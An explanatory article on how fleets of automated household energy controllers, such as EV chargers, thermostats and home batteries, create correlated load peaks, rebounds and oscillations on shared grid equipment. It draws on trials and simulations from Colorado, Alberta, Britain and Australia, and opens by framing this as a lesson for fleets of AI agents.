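# What automated energy and home controllers show about many interacting AI agents

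## How household controllers share an electricity grid

A household energy controller is a device or program that runs an appliance for one owner. Thermostats, car chargers and home batteries all contain one. It follows a rule, a schedule or a policy learned from data, and it controls a few kilowatts at most. A fleet is a large number of controllers acting at once on the same infrastructure, whether or not one company runs them, and it can affect a regional power system. Utilities have dealt with fleets for decades. Their experience is relevant to a newer kind of fleet made up of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that buy, book or schedule things for a user.

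Suppose 16 houses on a street share one transformer rated at 50 kVA, which is close to 50 kW for household purposes. Every house has an electric car and a 7 kW charger, and every owner has set the charger to start when the supplier's cheap rate begins at 7 pm. At 6:59 the houses draw perhaps 30 kW between them. A minute later they draw 142 kW, nearly three times the transformer's rating.

Each charger is working correctly, filling its car at the lowest price available, as its owner wanted. The surge is a problem only because the cars all charge at the same time. If each car needs 10 kWh, the surge lasts about an hour and a half. The same charging spread over the twelve hours before 7 am would average 13 kW, which the transformer could carry easily.

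### Diversity

Utilities size a street's transformer for less than the load of every device running at once. They rely on diversity, which means that devices run at different times, so their combined peak is far below the sum of their individual peaks. Engineers measure this with the coincidence factor, which is the group's peak demand divided by the sum of its members' individual peak demands. The diversity factor is the reciprocal of the coincidence factor.

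Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory measured how much households' peak demands coincide in *Evaluating Load Coincidence and Distribution Grid Impacts of Residential EV Charging* (2025). They took a week of 15-minute smart-meter readings from more than 19,000 mostly residential customers in two Colorado cities, drew a thousand random groups of each size from 1 to 50 customers, and averaged the top quarter of the results. The coincidence factor fell as the groups grew and levelled off near 0.44 at 50 homes. On those figures, a 25 kVA transformer can serve 6 homes, a 50 kVA transformer 16, and a 100 kVA transformer 36. The allowance per home falls from about 4.2 kVA on the smallest transformer to 2.8 kVA on the largest, because homes in a larger group are less likely to all peak together.

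The 16 houses in the example are therefore realistic, but a car in every drive is not yet, so the researchers also modelled a 2030 case in which about 26% of customers have a charger at home. On one sample feeder (the line that carries power from a substation to, here, some 4,800 customers), cars that began charging as soon as their owners plugged them in raised the peak by 55%. Cars that all waited for the 7 pm rate change raised it by 143%. When each car instead charged at random times while parked, still at the lowest cost the tariff allowed, the peak rose by about 12%. Owners could therefore save as much without all their cars starting at 7 pm. The cars started together because of a tie-breaking rule, "as soon as possible", that nobody had reason to think about when looking at one car.

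These results come from a simulation, not from field measurements of new peaks. In the model, every car owner is enrolled, so it overstates the spike for any tariff that only some owners take up. The researchers also had to fill gaps in the utility's records of its low-voltage wiring. The order of the three cases is easier to trust than the exact percentages.

Much of the ordinary diversity comes from how thermostats work. A thermostat set to 22 °C switches the air conditioner on when the room reaches, say, 22.5 °C and off at 21.5 °C, because a compressor that started and stopped at every hundredth of a degree would soon wear out. The room then warms at a rate that depends on the house and the weather. If cooling takes 8 minutes and warming takes 12, the air conditioner runs 40% of the time, drawing its full 3 kW while it runs and almost nothing otherwise. The neighbours' air conditioners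 go through similar cycles but at different times, so roughly four in ten are running at any instant.

### Balance from second to second

The street's transformer limits demand locally. Across the whole grid, generation must match demand at every moment, because the wires store almost no energy. Large generators spinning in step set the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles a second in Britain and Australia and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls within seconds. Operators keep batteries and part-loaded power stations ready to respond automatically. If that reserve is too small and the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect whole districts to protect the rest of the system.

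A fleet of electric cars can help balance the national grid and still exceed the limits of local equipment. If many cars on one street charge at two in the morning to use surplus wind power, for example, they can overload the street's transformer.

### Ways of steering a controller

Most household controllers share the grid through one of six arrangements. These differ in what information each device receives and whether anyone can see the whole fleet.

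- A fixed schedule: the owner or the manufacturer sets a clock time, and the device starts then, whatever the state of the grid.
- A time-of-use tariff: the price changes at fixed hours known in advance. The tariff switches nothing by itself. People and charger software respond to it, usually by moving consumption to just after the price falls.
- A real-time price: the price follows the wholesale market, hour by hour or half-hour by half-hour, and the controller shifts consumption towards the cheaper intervals. If enough controllers do so, their response changes the price they are responding to.
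- A demand-response event: a grid operator or supplier asks customers to change their use for a stated period, or pays them to. The US energy regulator uses a wider definition in FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), which also counts reactions to ordinary price changes. During the heat wave of June 2025 such calls cut the peak by more than 4,000 MW at PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States whose demand reached about 162,000 MW.
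- A virtual power plant: one company coordinates many home devices so that the grid can call on them like a power station. Rewiring America (2026), a non-profit that promotes home electrification, described a Californian example that links home batteries, smart devices and heat pumps and aims to enrol over 20,000 devices that customers already own.
- The device's own reading of grid frequency: the controller measures the frequency at its socket and cuts its load when the reading drops past a threshold. It needs no message from anyone. The frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so devices with the same threshold react almost together.

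One charger may follow several of these at once, such as a time-of-use tariff on most days and a virtual power plant on a few. Under a schedule, a tariff or a frequency threshold, nobody directs the fleet while it is running. The operator of a virtual power plant can see its customers' devices together and stagger when they run, but it cannot see the other fleets on the same wires.

### How many there are

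British households have taken up the newer tariffs mainly for their cars. The energy regulator Ofgem's *State of the Market Report* (2026) counted 835,000 households on smart time-of-use tariffs in July 2025, up from 497,000 a year earlier. That is 2.8% of the market, and 653,000 of those households were on tariffs designed for electric cars. The consultancy LCP Delta's *Beyond Tariffs* (2025) counts 2.6 million time-of-use households out of 19 million at five suppliers. Its count is higher because it includes 2 million households on older fixed-hour tariffs such as Economy 7, which offered cheap night-time power long before smart meters. It also counts 300,000 customers who have handed control to automatic energy management.

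The smart share will probably grow quickly, because the rules behind it are changing. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) reports that 11.3 million British smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement by mid-June 2026, with the rest due by May 2027. A supplier then pays for what its customers used in each half-hour instead of an assumed daily pattern, so it has a reason to sell tariffs that vary by the half-hour. The update also reports that the national grid operator has made it easier for units smaller than 1 MW, the scale at which groups of home devices operate, to enter one of its frequency-response services.

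For 2023, FERC staff counted 18.2 million US customers, including businesses, on time-varying prices and 10.6 million in retail demand-response programmes. The country has about 167 million meters. ACEEE, an energy-efficiency research group, puts enrolment in demand response below 7% of households, and cites a 2025 finding that about 16% of households with internet access had a smart thermostat. Even so, Everyday Electric (2026), which until recently traded as Renew Home, says it runs the country's largest residential virtual power plant, with over 6 GW across millions of homes. This is the company's own figure for capacity, and it doesn't show how much demand would fall on a given afternoon. Virtual power plants also include customers other than households. The research firm Wood Mackenzie, as reported in Energy-Storage.news' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity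 in 2024*, found 37.5 GW of virtual power plants in North America in 2025, and residential customers supplied only 10.2% of the part that sells into wholesale markets.

Australia has moved fastest on batteries. ESS News reported in *Australia installs 400,000 home batteries in 10 months for 11.2 GWh* (2026) that households and small businesses had added about as much storage under a national subsidy as large grid-scale projects added in the year to March 2026. The total has since passed 500,000 batteries, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Half a million cheaper home batteries bringing down bills*, which also cites the national market operator's finding that home batteries are lowering the evening peak. The grid often needs batteries to act together like this, but the size of their combined effect matters. If each battery can charge or discharge at 5 kW (an assumed but ordinary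 figure), half a million starting to charge at once would add 2.5 GW of demand, the output of two or three large power stations.

### What correlation does to the total

A short calculation shows how much it matters that devices run independently. If N identical devices each draw power P when on and nothing when off, and each is on for a share p of the time, the average total load is NpP.

The variance, the usual measure of spread around that average, takes one more step. Write X = 1 when a device is on and X = 0 when it is off. The variance of X is p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between any two devices: 0 if they run independently, 1 if they always switch together. Then each pair has covariance r p(1 − p). The variance of the sum is the N individual variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and converting from a count of devices to power multiplies everything by P²:

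Variance of total load = N p(1 − p) P² [1 + (N − 1) r]

A group of 1,000 air conditioners that each draw 3 kW and run 40% of the time has an average load of 1,000 × 0.4 × 3 kW = 1.2 MW. With r = 0, the variance is 1,000 × 0.24 × 9 = 2,160 kW², and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 47 kW, or 4% of the average. A planner could nearly ignore that. With r = 0.1, the bracket grows from 1 to 100.9 and the standard deviation rises tenfold, to about 467 kW. If all the machines run at once, the load is 3 MW.

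A correlation of 0.1 has a mild effect between two houses. If one air conditioner is on, the chance that the other is on rises from 40% to 46%. But the formula multiplies r by N − 1, so a correlation of only 0.001 doubles the variance for a thousand devices, and 0.000001 is enough for a million. Testing controllers one or two at a time will not reveal the problem.

Adding more homes does not solve the problem either. When N devices run independently, the spread in their total load, relative to the average, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Correlation keeps that relative spread from falling below √[r(1 − p)/p], which for these air conditioners is 39% of the average load, however many there are.

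The formula is also limited because it gives the spread of the load but not the shape of its distribution, so two fleets with r = 0.1 can behave very differently. In one, hot and mild spells push the share of machines running up to about 55% and down to about 25%, and the load stays below roughly 1.8 MW. In the other, the machines run independently nine-tenths of the time, and for the remaining tenth a common signal switches them all on or all off. This second fleet has the same average and variance as the first, but it reaches the full 3 MW about 4% of the time, or nearly an hour a day, and its transformer has to withstand that load. Judging a fleet therefore requires knowing what causes the correlation as well as how large it is.

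Five failures recur when automated systems share infrastructure. A shared trigger is a signal, such as the hour when a tariff changes, that makes many controllers act at the same moment. A rebound is the surge in demand after a demand-response event, when the devices that were held back catch up together. An oscillation occurs when controllers respond so strongly to price changes that they keep reversing them. The other two are better known from markets than from homes. Tacit collusion occurs when sellers' pricing programs hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. A cascade is a chain of automatic reactions, as in a flash crash, when automated trading drives a market down within minutes and most of the fall soon reverses.

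## Find the signals that make controllers act together

A shared trigger must be something many controllers can read at once: a clock, a price, a forecast, a command or the state of the grid. The search starts with a list of one device's inputs, which is short for most household devices. For each input, the list gives the value at which the device switches, who sets that value and how many other devices receive the same input.

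| Input | Example | When devices move together | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory default | A thermostat's morning warm-up time | Daily, at the default hour | Manuals, and the share of owners who never changed the setting |
| Clock time | A charger timer set to midnight | On the hour or half-hour | Device settings and logs |
| Tariff boundary | A cheap rate that begins at 00:30 | In the first minutes of the cheap rate | Tariff tables and customer numbers |
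| Forecast | A price forecast that several battery apps use | At the hour the forecast marks as cheapest | The software makers' data suppliers |
| Remote command | A charging schedule from one company | When the command takes effect | The company's dispatch log |
| Grid condition | A frequency threshold, or power returning after an outage | Within seconds | Technical standards and device software |

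Inputs that look separate can have one origin. Three battery app companies may each advertise their own optimizer but buy the same price forecast, which counts as one signal. Owners also add signals, because people who set timers by hand tend to pick a round hour or the start of the cheap rate. It also helps to check how a device chooses among equally priced hours, since that rule alone caused the 7 pm surge in the Colorado simulation.

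The next step is to estimate how much load each input can switch. Suppose a town has 3,000 electric cars, 60% of the owners are on one tariff, 40% of those plug in on a given night, and each charger draws 7 kW. The start of the cheap rate can switch on 3,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 7 kW, or about 5 MW. A full estimate repeats this calculation for the feeder and for each street transformer.

Factory defaults are easy to leave off the list because no owner chose them. Zachary Lee and Max Zhang, engineers at Cornell University, warned about them in *Unintended Consequences of Smart Thermostats in the Transition to Electrified Heating* (2022), which used data from real homes with Ecobee thermostats. Ecobee's default schedule raises the heating in the morning. A house that follows it saves energy overnight, but when many houses do, their heating starts together before people get up. Lee and Zhang's model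 projected that this would raise peak demand by nearly 50% in homes with electric heating. Heat pumps were still rare, they noted, and gas furnaces that start together add little to the electrical load.

### Check the list against load data

A list of the controllers' inputs gives the candidate signals, and load data show which ones the devices follow. The simplest evidence is a count of start times. If 400 chargers each started once a night, at times spread evenly over ten hours, about three would start in each five-minute interval, and chance would seldom produce more than ten. If 150 start in the five minutes after 00:30, a shared signal is triggering them.

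Often the only data are meter readings for the whole house, but analysts can still compare the group's coincidence factor before and after a new tariff or default takes effect. Ten homes that each peak at 9 kW and together peak at 40 kW have a factor of 0.44. If their combined peak later rises to 70 kW while the individual peaks stay at 9 kW, the factor rises to 0.78, which means the homes' peaks coincide much more than before.

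Subtracting the average daily pattern before calculating correlations can hide a signal that homes share. Analysts often do this so that ordinary routines such as cooking dinner don't count as a link between homes. But if a tariff starts the same chargers every night, the surge is part of the average day, so it is subtracted too. Analysts can look for triggers that recur at a fixed hour as a step in the average day, and for irregular ones, such as a forecast or a remote command, in what is left after the subtraction.

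The interval between readings also matters. Half-hourly meters will detect cars that charge for hours, but they can miss a burst of compressors restarting, because a 100 kW surge that lasts five minutes adds only 17 kW to a half-hourly average.

A sudden jump in demand is also weak evidence by itself that controllers acted together. Demand in New South Wales rose by 460 MW in five minutes on 20 December 2025. McArdle (2025), in *A +460MW jump in NSW demand*, noted that output from large solar farms dropped over the same minutes. He suggested that rooftop solar output might have dropped too, though he had not checked. Rooftop solar supplies homes before their demand reaches the grid, so passing cloud can look like thousands of appliances switching on.

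An analyst can tell the two apart by checking whether the jump follows the suspected signal. If the signal is the cause, the jump should move when the tariff hour moves and should be absent from similar homes that don't receive the signal. The strongest test is an experiment that randomly assigns which homes receive the signal.

### A randomized test on car owners in Alberta

Bailey, Brown and colleagues ran such an experiment in Alberta, Canada, with the distribution company FortisAlberta and the charging app Optiwatt (*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, 2025). They recruited the owners of 202 electric cars, recorded the cars' charging from April 2023, and randomly divided the cars into three groups in July.

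- The control group of 62 cars stayed on a flat price and heard nothing more about the trial.
- The time-of-use group of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents for every kWh they charged at home between 10 am and 2 pm or between 10 pm and 6 am. The reward cut the price of that electricity by about 19%.
- The managed group of 70 cars earned the same amount for all home charging, at any hour, and in return let Optiwatt choose the times. Owners gave a departure time and a target charge. They could press a "Charge Now" button, but then lost that day's reward.

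Few streets in Alberta have ten electric cars, so the researchers built virtual transformers. They grouped ten cars from the same arm of the trial as if they shared a transformer, added a typical household load for ten homes, and set the transformer's capacity randomly each day between 12 and 24 kW. They counted any charging above the remaining capacity as a violation, measured in kWh. In the managed group, Optiwatt's software also used the limit to control charging, sequencing the ten cars to stay under it where it could.

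Bailey and colleagues estimated that the time-of-use reward, as intended, cut charging in peak hours by about 48% and raised it in off-peak hours by 54%. Violations fell by about 70% in peak hours but rose by 133% in off-peak hours, with a sharp increase as soon as the evening reward period opened at 10 pm. The researchers call these new surges "shadow peaks".

In the managed group, peak-hour violations fell by about 66%, nearly as much as under time-of-use pricing, and off-peak violations did not change significantly. Management changed which neighbour charged at what time, but barely altered how much the cars charged in each period.

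The trial's peak and off-peak periods each cover twelve hours, so the two effects can be added up over a day. Under time-of-use pricing, total violations rose by roughly 10% from the pre-trial level, which is small enough to be noise. The pricing had moved the overload from the evening to the night without reducing it. Under managed charging, total violations fell by roughly 47% from the pre-trial level.

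These percentages depend on the capacity limits that the researchers chose. They deliberately drew tight limits more often than loose ones. The average maximum demand on a ten-car transformer does not depend on those limits, and a utility has to buy enough transformer capacity to meet that maximum. Average maximum demand was 24% higher in the time-of-use group than in the control group. In the managed group, it was 17% lower than in the control group and 33% lower than in the time-of-use group.

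Bailey and colleagues explain the result with a sizing rule that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964:

Required capacity = sum over all homes of (average demand + λ × K × σ)

Average demand here means a home's average demand at the time of the group's peak. σ measures how much one home's demand varies around that average, K is the correlation between the home's demand and the whole group's, and λ is a safety margin. For N similar homes in which any two have correlation r, K equals √[(1 + (N − 1)r)/N].

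In an invented example, ten homes each have an average demand of 2 kW and a σ of 2 kW, and λ is 2. If the homes vary independently, K is 0.32 and the transformer needs a capacity of about 33 kW. If r is 0.3, K rises to 0.61 and the required capacity to about 44 kW, over a third more, even though each home's average use and swings are unchanged. An electric car raises σ because its charger draws more power than almost anything else in the house, and a shared tariff hour then raises K.

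These results combine measured charging times with hypothetical transformers, each assumed to serve ten electric cars. Real neighbours may resemble one another more than randomly grouped owners do, so Bailey and colleagues regrouped the control and time-of-use cars by similar charging habits, and the effect of the tariff hardly changed. They also found that the gap in maximum demand between the two groups widened as they increased the number of cars on each transformer from two to ten. Outside the trial, cars in 14 American cities whose owners reported being on a time-of-use tariff charged most at midnight, when many such tariffs reach their lowest price. The Alberta reward was small. Some California tariffs differ by the equivalent of 50 Canadian cents between peak and off-peak, and a bigger difference would probably draw more cars into the cheap hours.

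The case for managed charging is somewhat weaker because more people left. Twenty cars dropped out of the managed group, nine out of the time-of-use group and three out of the control group. Nine of the twenty managed cars were Teslas that lost their connection after password errors, and without such errors the difference in dropout between the managed and time-of-use groups was not statistically significant. The researchers reran the analysis with each missing car's behaviour replaced by that of a control car. The managed group's fall in peak-hour violations shrank from 0.72 to 0.62 kWh per hour, and its advantage over the time-of-use group at off-peak times barely changed. Owners who stayed overrode only 44 of 5,743 managed sessions. However, they had all volunteered for a charging trial, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen in a programme that enrolled everyone.

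### British evidence on the overnight peak

British homes show the same pattern. In *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, Rowland analysed half-hourly electricity meter readings from 854 homes over one week in November 2024. The households were volunteers in the Living Lab, a panel run by the British energy research centre Energy Systems Catapult. The 446 homes without an electric car used the most electricity between 5 and 5:30 pm and little overnight. The 408 homes with an electric car and a charger peaked in the middle of the night. Their demand spiked at 00:30, when the cheap rate began on Octopus Go, a popular electric car tariff, and fell at 05:30, when that rate ended.

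The abrupt start at half past midnight and the abrupt stop five hours later are good evidence of a shared signal. If the cars charged simply because their owners were asleep, their charging would form a broad hump through the night. Rowland also chose a week with typical weather and no demand-response trials, which rules out two other explanations.

In the panel, where about half the homes had electric cars, the measured night peak was twice the early evening peak. Rowland put the share of British homes with a charger at around 3%, so applying this result to the whole country is a projection. It could be too low, because owners typically charge at home two or three times a week, and many more of the cars might charge together on the night before a holiday weekend.

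Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (2025), tried to find what share of homes must have an electric car before the night peak exceeds the evening peak. They recorded charging in 96 homes, also from the Living Lab. The company ev.energy scheduled the charging to suit each owner's tariff. They used this data to simulate two local networks, of 120 and 205 homes, and varied the transformer size, the positions of the cars along the wires and the share of homes with a car (from 10% to 80%).

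At low shares, the charging spread out over the night and did little harm. From 20%, a separate peak formed at around 1 am. It was about as high as the evening peak between 20% and 30%, and consistently higher above 30%. The paper's abstract gives the crossover as 20–30%, but its detailed results give 30% for all twelve combinations of network, transformer and car position. At its largest, the night peak was 2.4 times the evening peak on the most heavily loaded network and four times on the others.

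Those twelve agreeing results are weaker support than they appear, because they all use charging data from the same 96 homes. They do show that the layout of the wires matters little compared with the timing. But they don't establish 30% as a general threshold, since a region with longer commutes, faster chargers or heavier evening cooking would have a different one. The field trial measured herding among real chargers, and the simulation scaled it up.

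A fleet under a single operator can still create a new peak. In the trial, one company scheduled all the cars, but it optimized each owner's bill and received no information about the load on the transformer, so it scheduled many of them to charge in the same cheap period. Optiwatt's software in Alberta avoided a new peak because it had the transformer's limit as an input. An inventory of signals should therefore record what information an operator lacks as well as what it sends. Samende and colleagues propose paying charging companies to keep their demand within a band set by the local network. Rowland would vary the cheapest hours from home to home, an idea related to randomized start times.

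### Free power at midday in Australia

Australia deliberately introduced a much larger shared signal in 2026. On sunny days the country often has more solar power at noon than it can use. From 1 July, larger electricity retailers in New South Wales, South Australia and South East Queensland had to offer households with smart meters three hours of free electricity in the middle of the day. According to Energy Innovation Toolkit's *Solar Sharer Offer*, an official guide for businesses, customers choose whether to join, can use up to 24 kWh free in each window, and pay 1 to 4 cents more per kWh at other times to cover the cost. Victoria added a similar offer on 1 October. The guide lists automatic appliance scheduling, smart car charging and battery optimization among the products that could use the free hours.

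The cap limits energy but hardly limits power. A 7 kW charger that runs for the full three hours uses 21 kWh, so it can start as soon as each window opens and never reach the cap. If 100,000 homes (an assumed number) each added 5 kW when the window opened, regional demand would jump by 500 MW.

Before the offer began, the Australian Energy Council (2026), which represents electricity retailers and generators, warned that local networks depend on diversity, meaning that customers use power at different times, and that consumption during the free period could affect local voltage. It said the size of the problem was not yet known because it depended on how many customers joined and how well the cap worked. *Another state launches Solar Sharer offer* (Vorrath, 2026) reported new warnings about the offer's drawbacks on the day Victoria's version began.

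Midday demand then jumped. *Stunning example of market working* (Vorrath, 2026) described a "major spike" in mid-October and linked it to a remark by the head of the national market operator that people were piling in with cars, batteries and appliances. The phrase doesn't give a size in megawatts, and the list of devices doesn't separate those started by people from those started by automation. A battery on a timer will start at 11:00 every day, even when nobody is home, whereas a person may start the washing machine by hand at 11:10.

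Device records would show whether devices or people caused the increase. Without them, the shape of the increase offers some evidence, because programmed devices produce a step within the first minute or two, while people produce a ramp that starts before the hour and continues after it. Devices probably account for a growing share of these increases. *Home batteries and time-of-use tariffs may be best combination* (Hannam, 2026) reports research from the Victoria Energy Policy Centre in which home batteries appeared to change how households respond to time-of-use tariffs.

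Higher midday demand in national figures could come from a few big batteries as well as from many homes. In *Batteries start to drive up midday prices*, Leitch (2026) compared the 30 days to early October with the same period a year earlier. Midday wholesale prices had risen from around zero to between $25 and $30 per MWh, while the evening peak price had fallen from about $130 to $95. He attributed the change mainly to large batteries, which buy at noon and sell in the evening.

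Daylight saving makes it possible to test whether the free windows cause a step in household demand. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Solar Sharer Offer fact sheet* (2026) fixes the windows in local time all year, and Queensland does not use daylight saving. In Queensland time, the windows in New South Wales and South East Queensland both open at 11:00 in winter. When daylight saving began on 4 October 2026, the New South Wales window moved to 10:00 and South Australia's moved from 12:30 to 11:30, while Queensland's stayed the same. A step in household demand that shifted by an hour in New South Wales and South Australia, but not in Queensland, would point strongly to the tariff. Changes in sunlight or cloud would not produce that pattern, and neither would a gradual build-up of large batteries.

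Even a large jump in demand at the start of the window may be welcome nationally, since the offer exists to use solar power that would otherwise be wasted, but the effect on each street still needs to be checked separately.

### Batteries that respond to their own house

A fleet that acts together can also help the grid. On 27 January 2026, with temperatures above 43 °C, electricity demand in Victoria broke a 17-year-old record by nearly 200 MW at 6 pm. In a speech that June, the head of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO, 2026) said that homes with solar panels and a battery each drew 1.4 kW less from the grid at that moment than homes with solar panels alone, a reduction of 80%. These figures imply that solar-only homes drew about 1.75 kW and battery homes about 0.35 kW. A reduction of 1.4 kW in each of about 140,000 homes would offset the margin by which demand beat the old record.

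Most of these batteries had no central control. Each stored surplus rooftop solar power by day and supplied its house in the evening. The operator's chief executive said that a year earlier the operator would not have expected such a large effect from passive batteries (Renew Economy, 2026). The scheme that subsidised many of them also tried to recruit owners into virtual power plants, but Renew Economy described that effort as far less successful.

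The comparison is not an experiment, and families with batteries may have larger or newer solar systems, different incomes, or different ways of cooling their homes. But the effect also appeared beyond one hot evening. Over the first three months of 2026, battery homes cut the power they drew from the grid during the evening peak by nearly a kilowatt on average.

An example with three houses shows why this works. At 6 pm the houses use 1, 2 and 4 kW, a total of 7 kW, and each has a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 5 kW. If each battery discharges just enough to supply its own house, the street draws nothing from the grid. If instead a cheap rate begins at 6 pm and every battery charges at full power, the houses draw 6, 7 and 9 kW, a total of 22 kW.

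In both cases the batteries act together, but they respond differently to the load on the wires. A battery that follows its own house discharges most where and when the house uses most. If every battery cancels 80% of its house's demand, the street's total falls by 80%, however similar the houses are. The battery also stops discharging once the house draws nothing from the grid. A battery that follows a clock adds its full charging power to the load whether the street is quiet or already overloaded.

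So correlation between devices made the total load of the air conditioners much more variable, but it is not harmful in itself. Each signal on the list needs to be checked for whether the response it causes will reduce the load on the shared equipment or add to it. Responding to a house's own meter reduces that load on most evenings, because houses and the grid tend to peak at about the same time. A cheap-rate hour adds load, which is safe only while the equipment has spare capacity, and the people who set the hour are usually planning for the national grid rather than for that equipment.

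A single battery may follow both kinds of signal on the same day. AEMO said some of the Victorian homes topped up their batteries during free-power periods offered by their retailers. Those batteries charged at a set time around midday, then discharged in the evening to match their own home's demand. The January result therefore supports the evening rule, but it doesn't show how many homes can start charging at 11:00 without straining local equipment.

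The evening rule is also limited by the energy in the battery. A full 10 kWh battery that supplies a steady 2.5 kW from 5 pm is empty at 9 pm, and the whole load of the house then returns to the grid. After a cloudy day, the batteries on a street may all start the evening half full. They will then run out earlier, possibly during the peak. Because the same clouds covered every roof, many of them may run out at about the same time.

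## Estimate the surge before and after a demand-response event

A demand-response event that switches off air conditioners postpones most of their cooling. The houses warm up while the units are off, and afterwards the units must remove that stored heat as well as the heat still leaking in. If they all restart at once, the rebound peak can exceed the peak the grid operator wanted to avoid. A planner can estimate the height and length of the rebound from a few facts about the houses.

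### The heat balance of one room

The simplest model treats a house as one room with a single temperature T:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R − mQ

C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. R is the resistance of the walls and roof to heat flow, and T_out is the outdoor temperature. Q is the rate at which the air conditioner removes heat while it runs, and m is 1 when it is running and 0 when it is off. The first term on the right is the heat leaking in, and the second is the heat pumped out.

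This example uses 1,000 identical houses with R = 2 °C/kW, C = 10 kWh/°C and Q = 14 kW. Each air conditioner draws 5.6 kW of electricity to remove 14 kW of heat. It is 32 °C outside and 20 °C inside.

1. Before the event, heat leaks into each house at 12/2 = 6 kW. The unit removes 14 kW, so it needs to run 6/14 of the time, or 43%. The average load is 1,000 × 0.43 × 5.6 kW, or 2.4 MW.
2. The operator switches every unit off for an hour, and the load falls to zero. Each house gains a little under 6 kWh of heat and warms by about 0.6 °C.
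3. When the hour ends, every house is too warm, so all 1,000 units start together and draw 5.6 MW.
4. About 6 kW of each unit's 14 kW goes on offsetting the heat that is still leaking in. The remaining 8 kW or so cools the house, and removing nearly 6 kWh at that rate takes about 43 minutes.

The exact solution gives the same figure. While the unit is off, the gap between the outdoor and indoor temperatures shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/RC), where RC is 20 hours. While the unit is on, the house cools towards T_out − RQ, which is 4 °C here. The recovery time is therefore 20 hours × ln[(T_end − 4)/(20 − 4)], where T_end is the temperature when the event ends. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

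| Outside | Time switched off | Normal load | Load after release | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 °C | 30 minutes | 2.4 MW | 5.6 MW | 22 minutes |
| 32 °C | 1 hour | 2.4 MW | 5.6 MW | 43 minutes |
| 32 °C | 2 hours | 2.4 MW | 5.6 MW | 83 minutes |
| 40 °C | 1 hour | 4.0 MW | 5.6 MW | 138 minutes |

A longer event makes the rebound last longer but doesn't raise its peak, because the load can't exceed what the units draw when they all run at once. On a hotter day, the rebound rises less above the normal load, but it lasts much longer because the units have less spare capacity for catching up.

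The event also saves very little energy. At 32 °C, an hour's switch-off avoids 2.4 MWh, but the rebound then uses 3.2 MW more than normal for 43 minutes, which adds back 2.3 MWh. The small saving remains because a warmer house lets in slightly less heat.

The example assumes that all the houses are identical and start at 20 °C, that every unit responds to the command, and that each one restarts when released and runs continuously until its house is back at 20 °C. The model also leaves out sunshine, humidity and the people indoors, and it treats the air and the walls as one store of heat, although air warms much faster. In a real fleet, differences between houses would make the peak end more gradually, and units that missed the command would lower it. The 5.6 MW is best treated as an upper limit, useful for checking whether a feeder could carry the load in the worst case.

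Many programmes now raise the thermostat setting by a few degrees instead of switching the unit off. If the operator in the example raises it by 1 °C, the units stay off for about an hour and three-quarters while the houses warm to 21 °C. After that they run almost as much as before, drawing 2.2 MW instead of 2.4 MW, so most of the reduction comes early in the event. When the setting drops back to 20 °C, the full 5.6 MW returns for 73 minutes.

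### Why the load can keep swinging

The example has so far ignored the thermostat's temperature band, which affects what happens after release. Suppose each thermostat starts the unit at 20.5 °C and stops it at 19.5 °C. Normally a unit stays off for about 100 minutes and runs for 75, and at any moment the houses are spread evenly across the band.

After an hour with the units switched off, every house is 0.6 °C warmer, and 600 of them are above 20.5 °C. The units in those 600 houses start immediately, taking the load to 3.4 MW. The other 400 houses reach 20.5 °C over the next 40 minutes, before any of the first 600 have finished cooling. The load therefore climbs to 5.6 MW and stays there for about 35 minutes, until the units begin to stop. Two hours after the release they are all off, and the load is zero for almost an hour. With identical houses, this pattern would repeat every 2 hours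 55 minutes indefinitely.

Houses that differ a little behave in a similar way for a while. Sinitsyn, Kundu and Backhaus (2012), in *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations*, simulated 10,000 air conditioners with a typical cycle of about 45 minutes. They switched all of them off for ten minutes and then returned them to normal control. The load, normally 60 MW, jumped above 100 MW and then swung up and down for several cycles. (These megawatts appear to count heat removed instead of electricity drawn, so the ratio is the useful figure: the peak was more than 1.7 times the normal load.)

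Sinitsyn and colleagues call the repeated swings parasitic oscillations and trace them to how the houses are spread across the temperature band. The command leaves a "kink", where too many houses are in one temperature range, and a "hole", a range with no houses. Each thermostat brings its own house back into the band without responding to the temperatures of the others, so the kink and the hole move through the cycle together. The load rises whenever the houses in the kink reach the temperature at which units start, and falls when they reach the temperature at which units stop.

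The houses fall out of step only because they differ from one another and because of random disturbances such as an open door. A house with a 45-minute cycle and one with a 48-minute cycle drift apart by three minutes each cycle, so they take seven or eight cycles to get half a cycle apart. In the simulation, the houses' thermal properties typically differed from the average by only about 7%. Real houses probably vary more, in which case the swings would fade sooner. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how long the swings would last on a real street.

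Switching every unit on for ten minutes caused the same problem, as did raising every thermostat by 0.4 °C at once. Neither case involves a price, so the mechanism is different from the price feedback that can cause oscillation.

Sinitsyn and colleagues also simulated a gentler way to raise the setting. A unit that is running when the command arrives keeps running until it reaches its old lower limit, and a unit that is resting stays off until it reaches the new upper limit. Each unit then adopts the new band. This keeps the houses evenly spread, and the load settled at its new level within about one cycle, without further swings. The method needs only a one-way broadcast, but the reduction builds up too slowly for an emergency that needs a response within seconds.

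### Staggered release

Letting the devices return at different times can also limit a rebound. In *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems*, Müller and Jansen (2018) tested this with heat pumps in occupied houses on the Danish island of Bornholm. Heating obeys the same equation with the heat flows reversed, because heat leaks out and the pump replaces it. Their system could stop a heat pump from running but could not make one start.

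The heat pumps in the same 74 houses were switched off for an hour on two occasions. Releasing all the pumps together raised the houses' demand to 64.8 kW above its expected level, while staggering the release over up to 45 minutes kept the rise below 32.6 kW.

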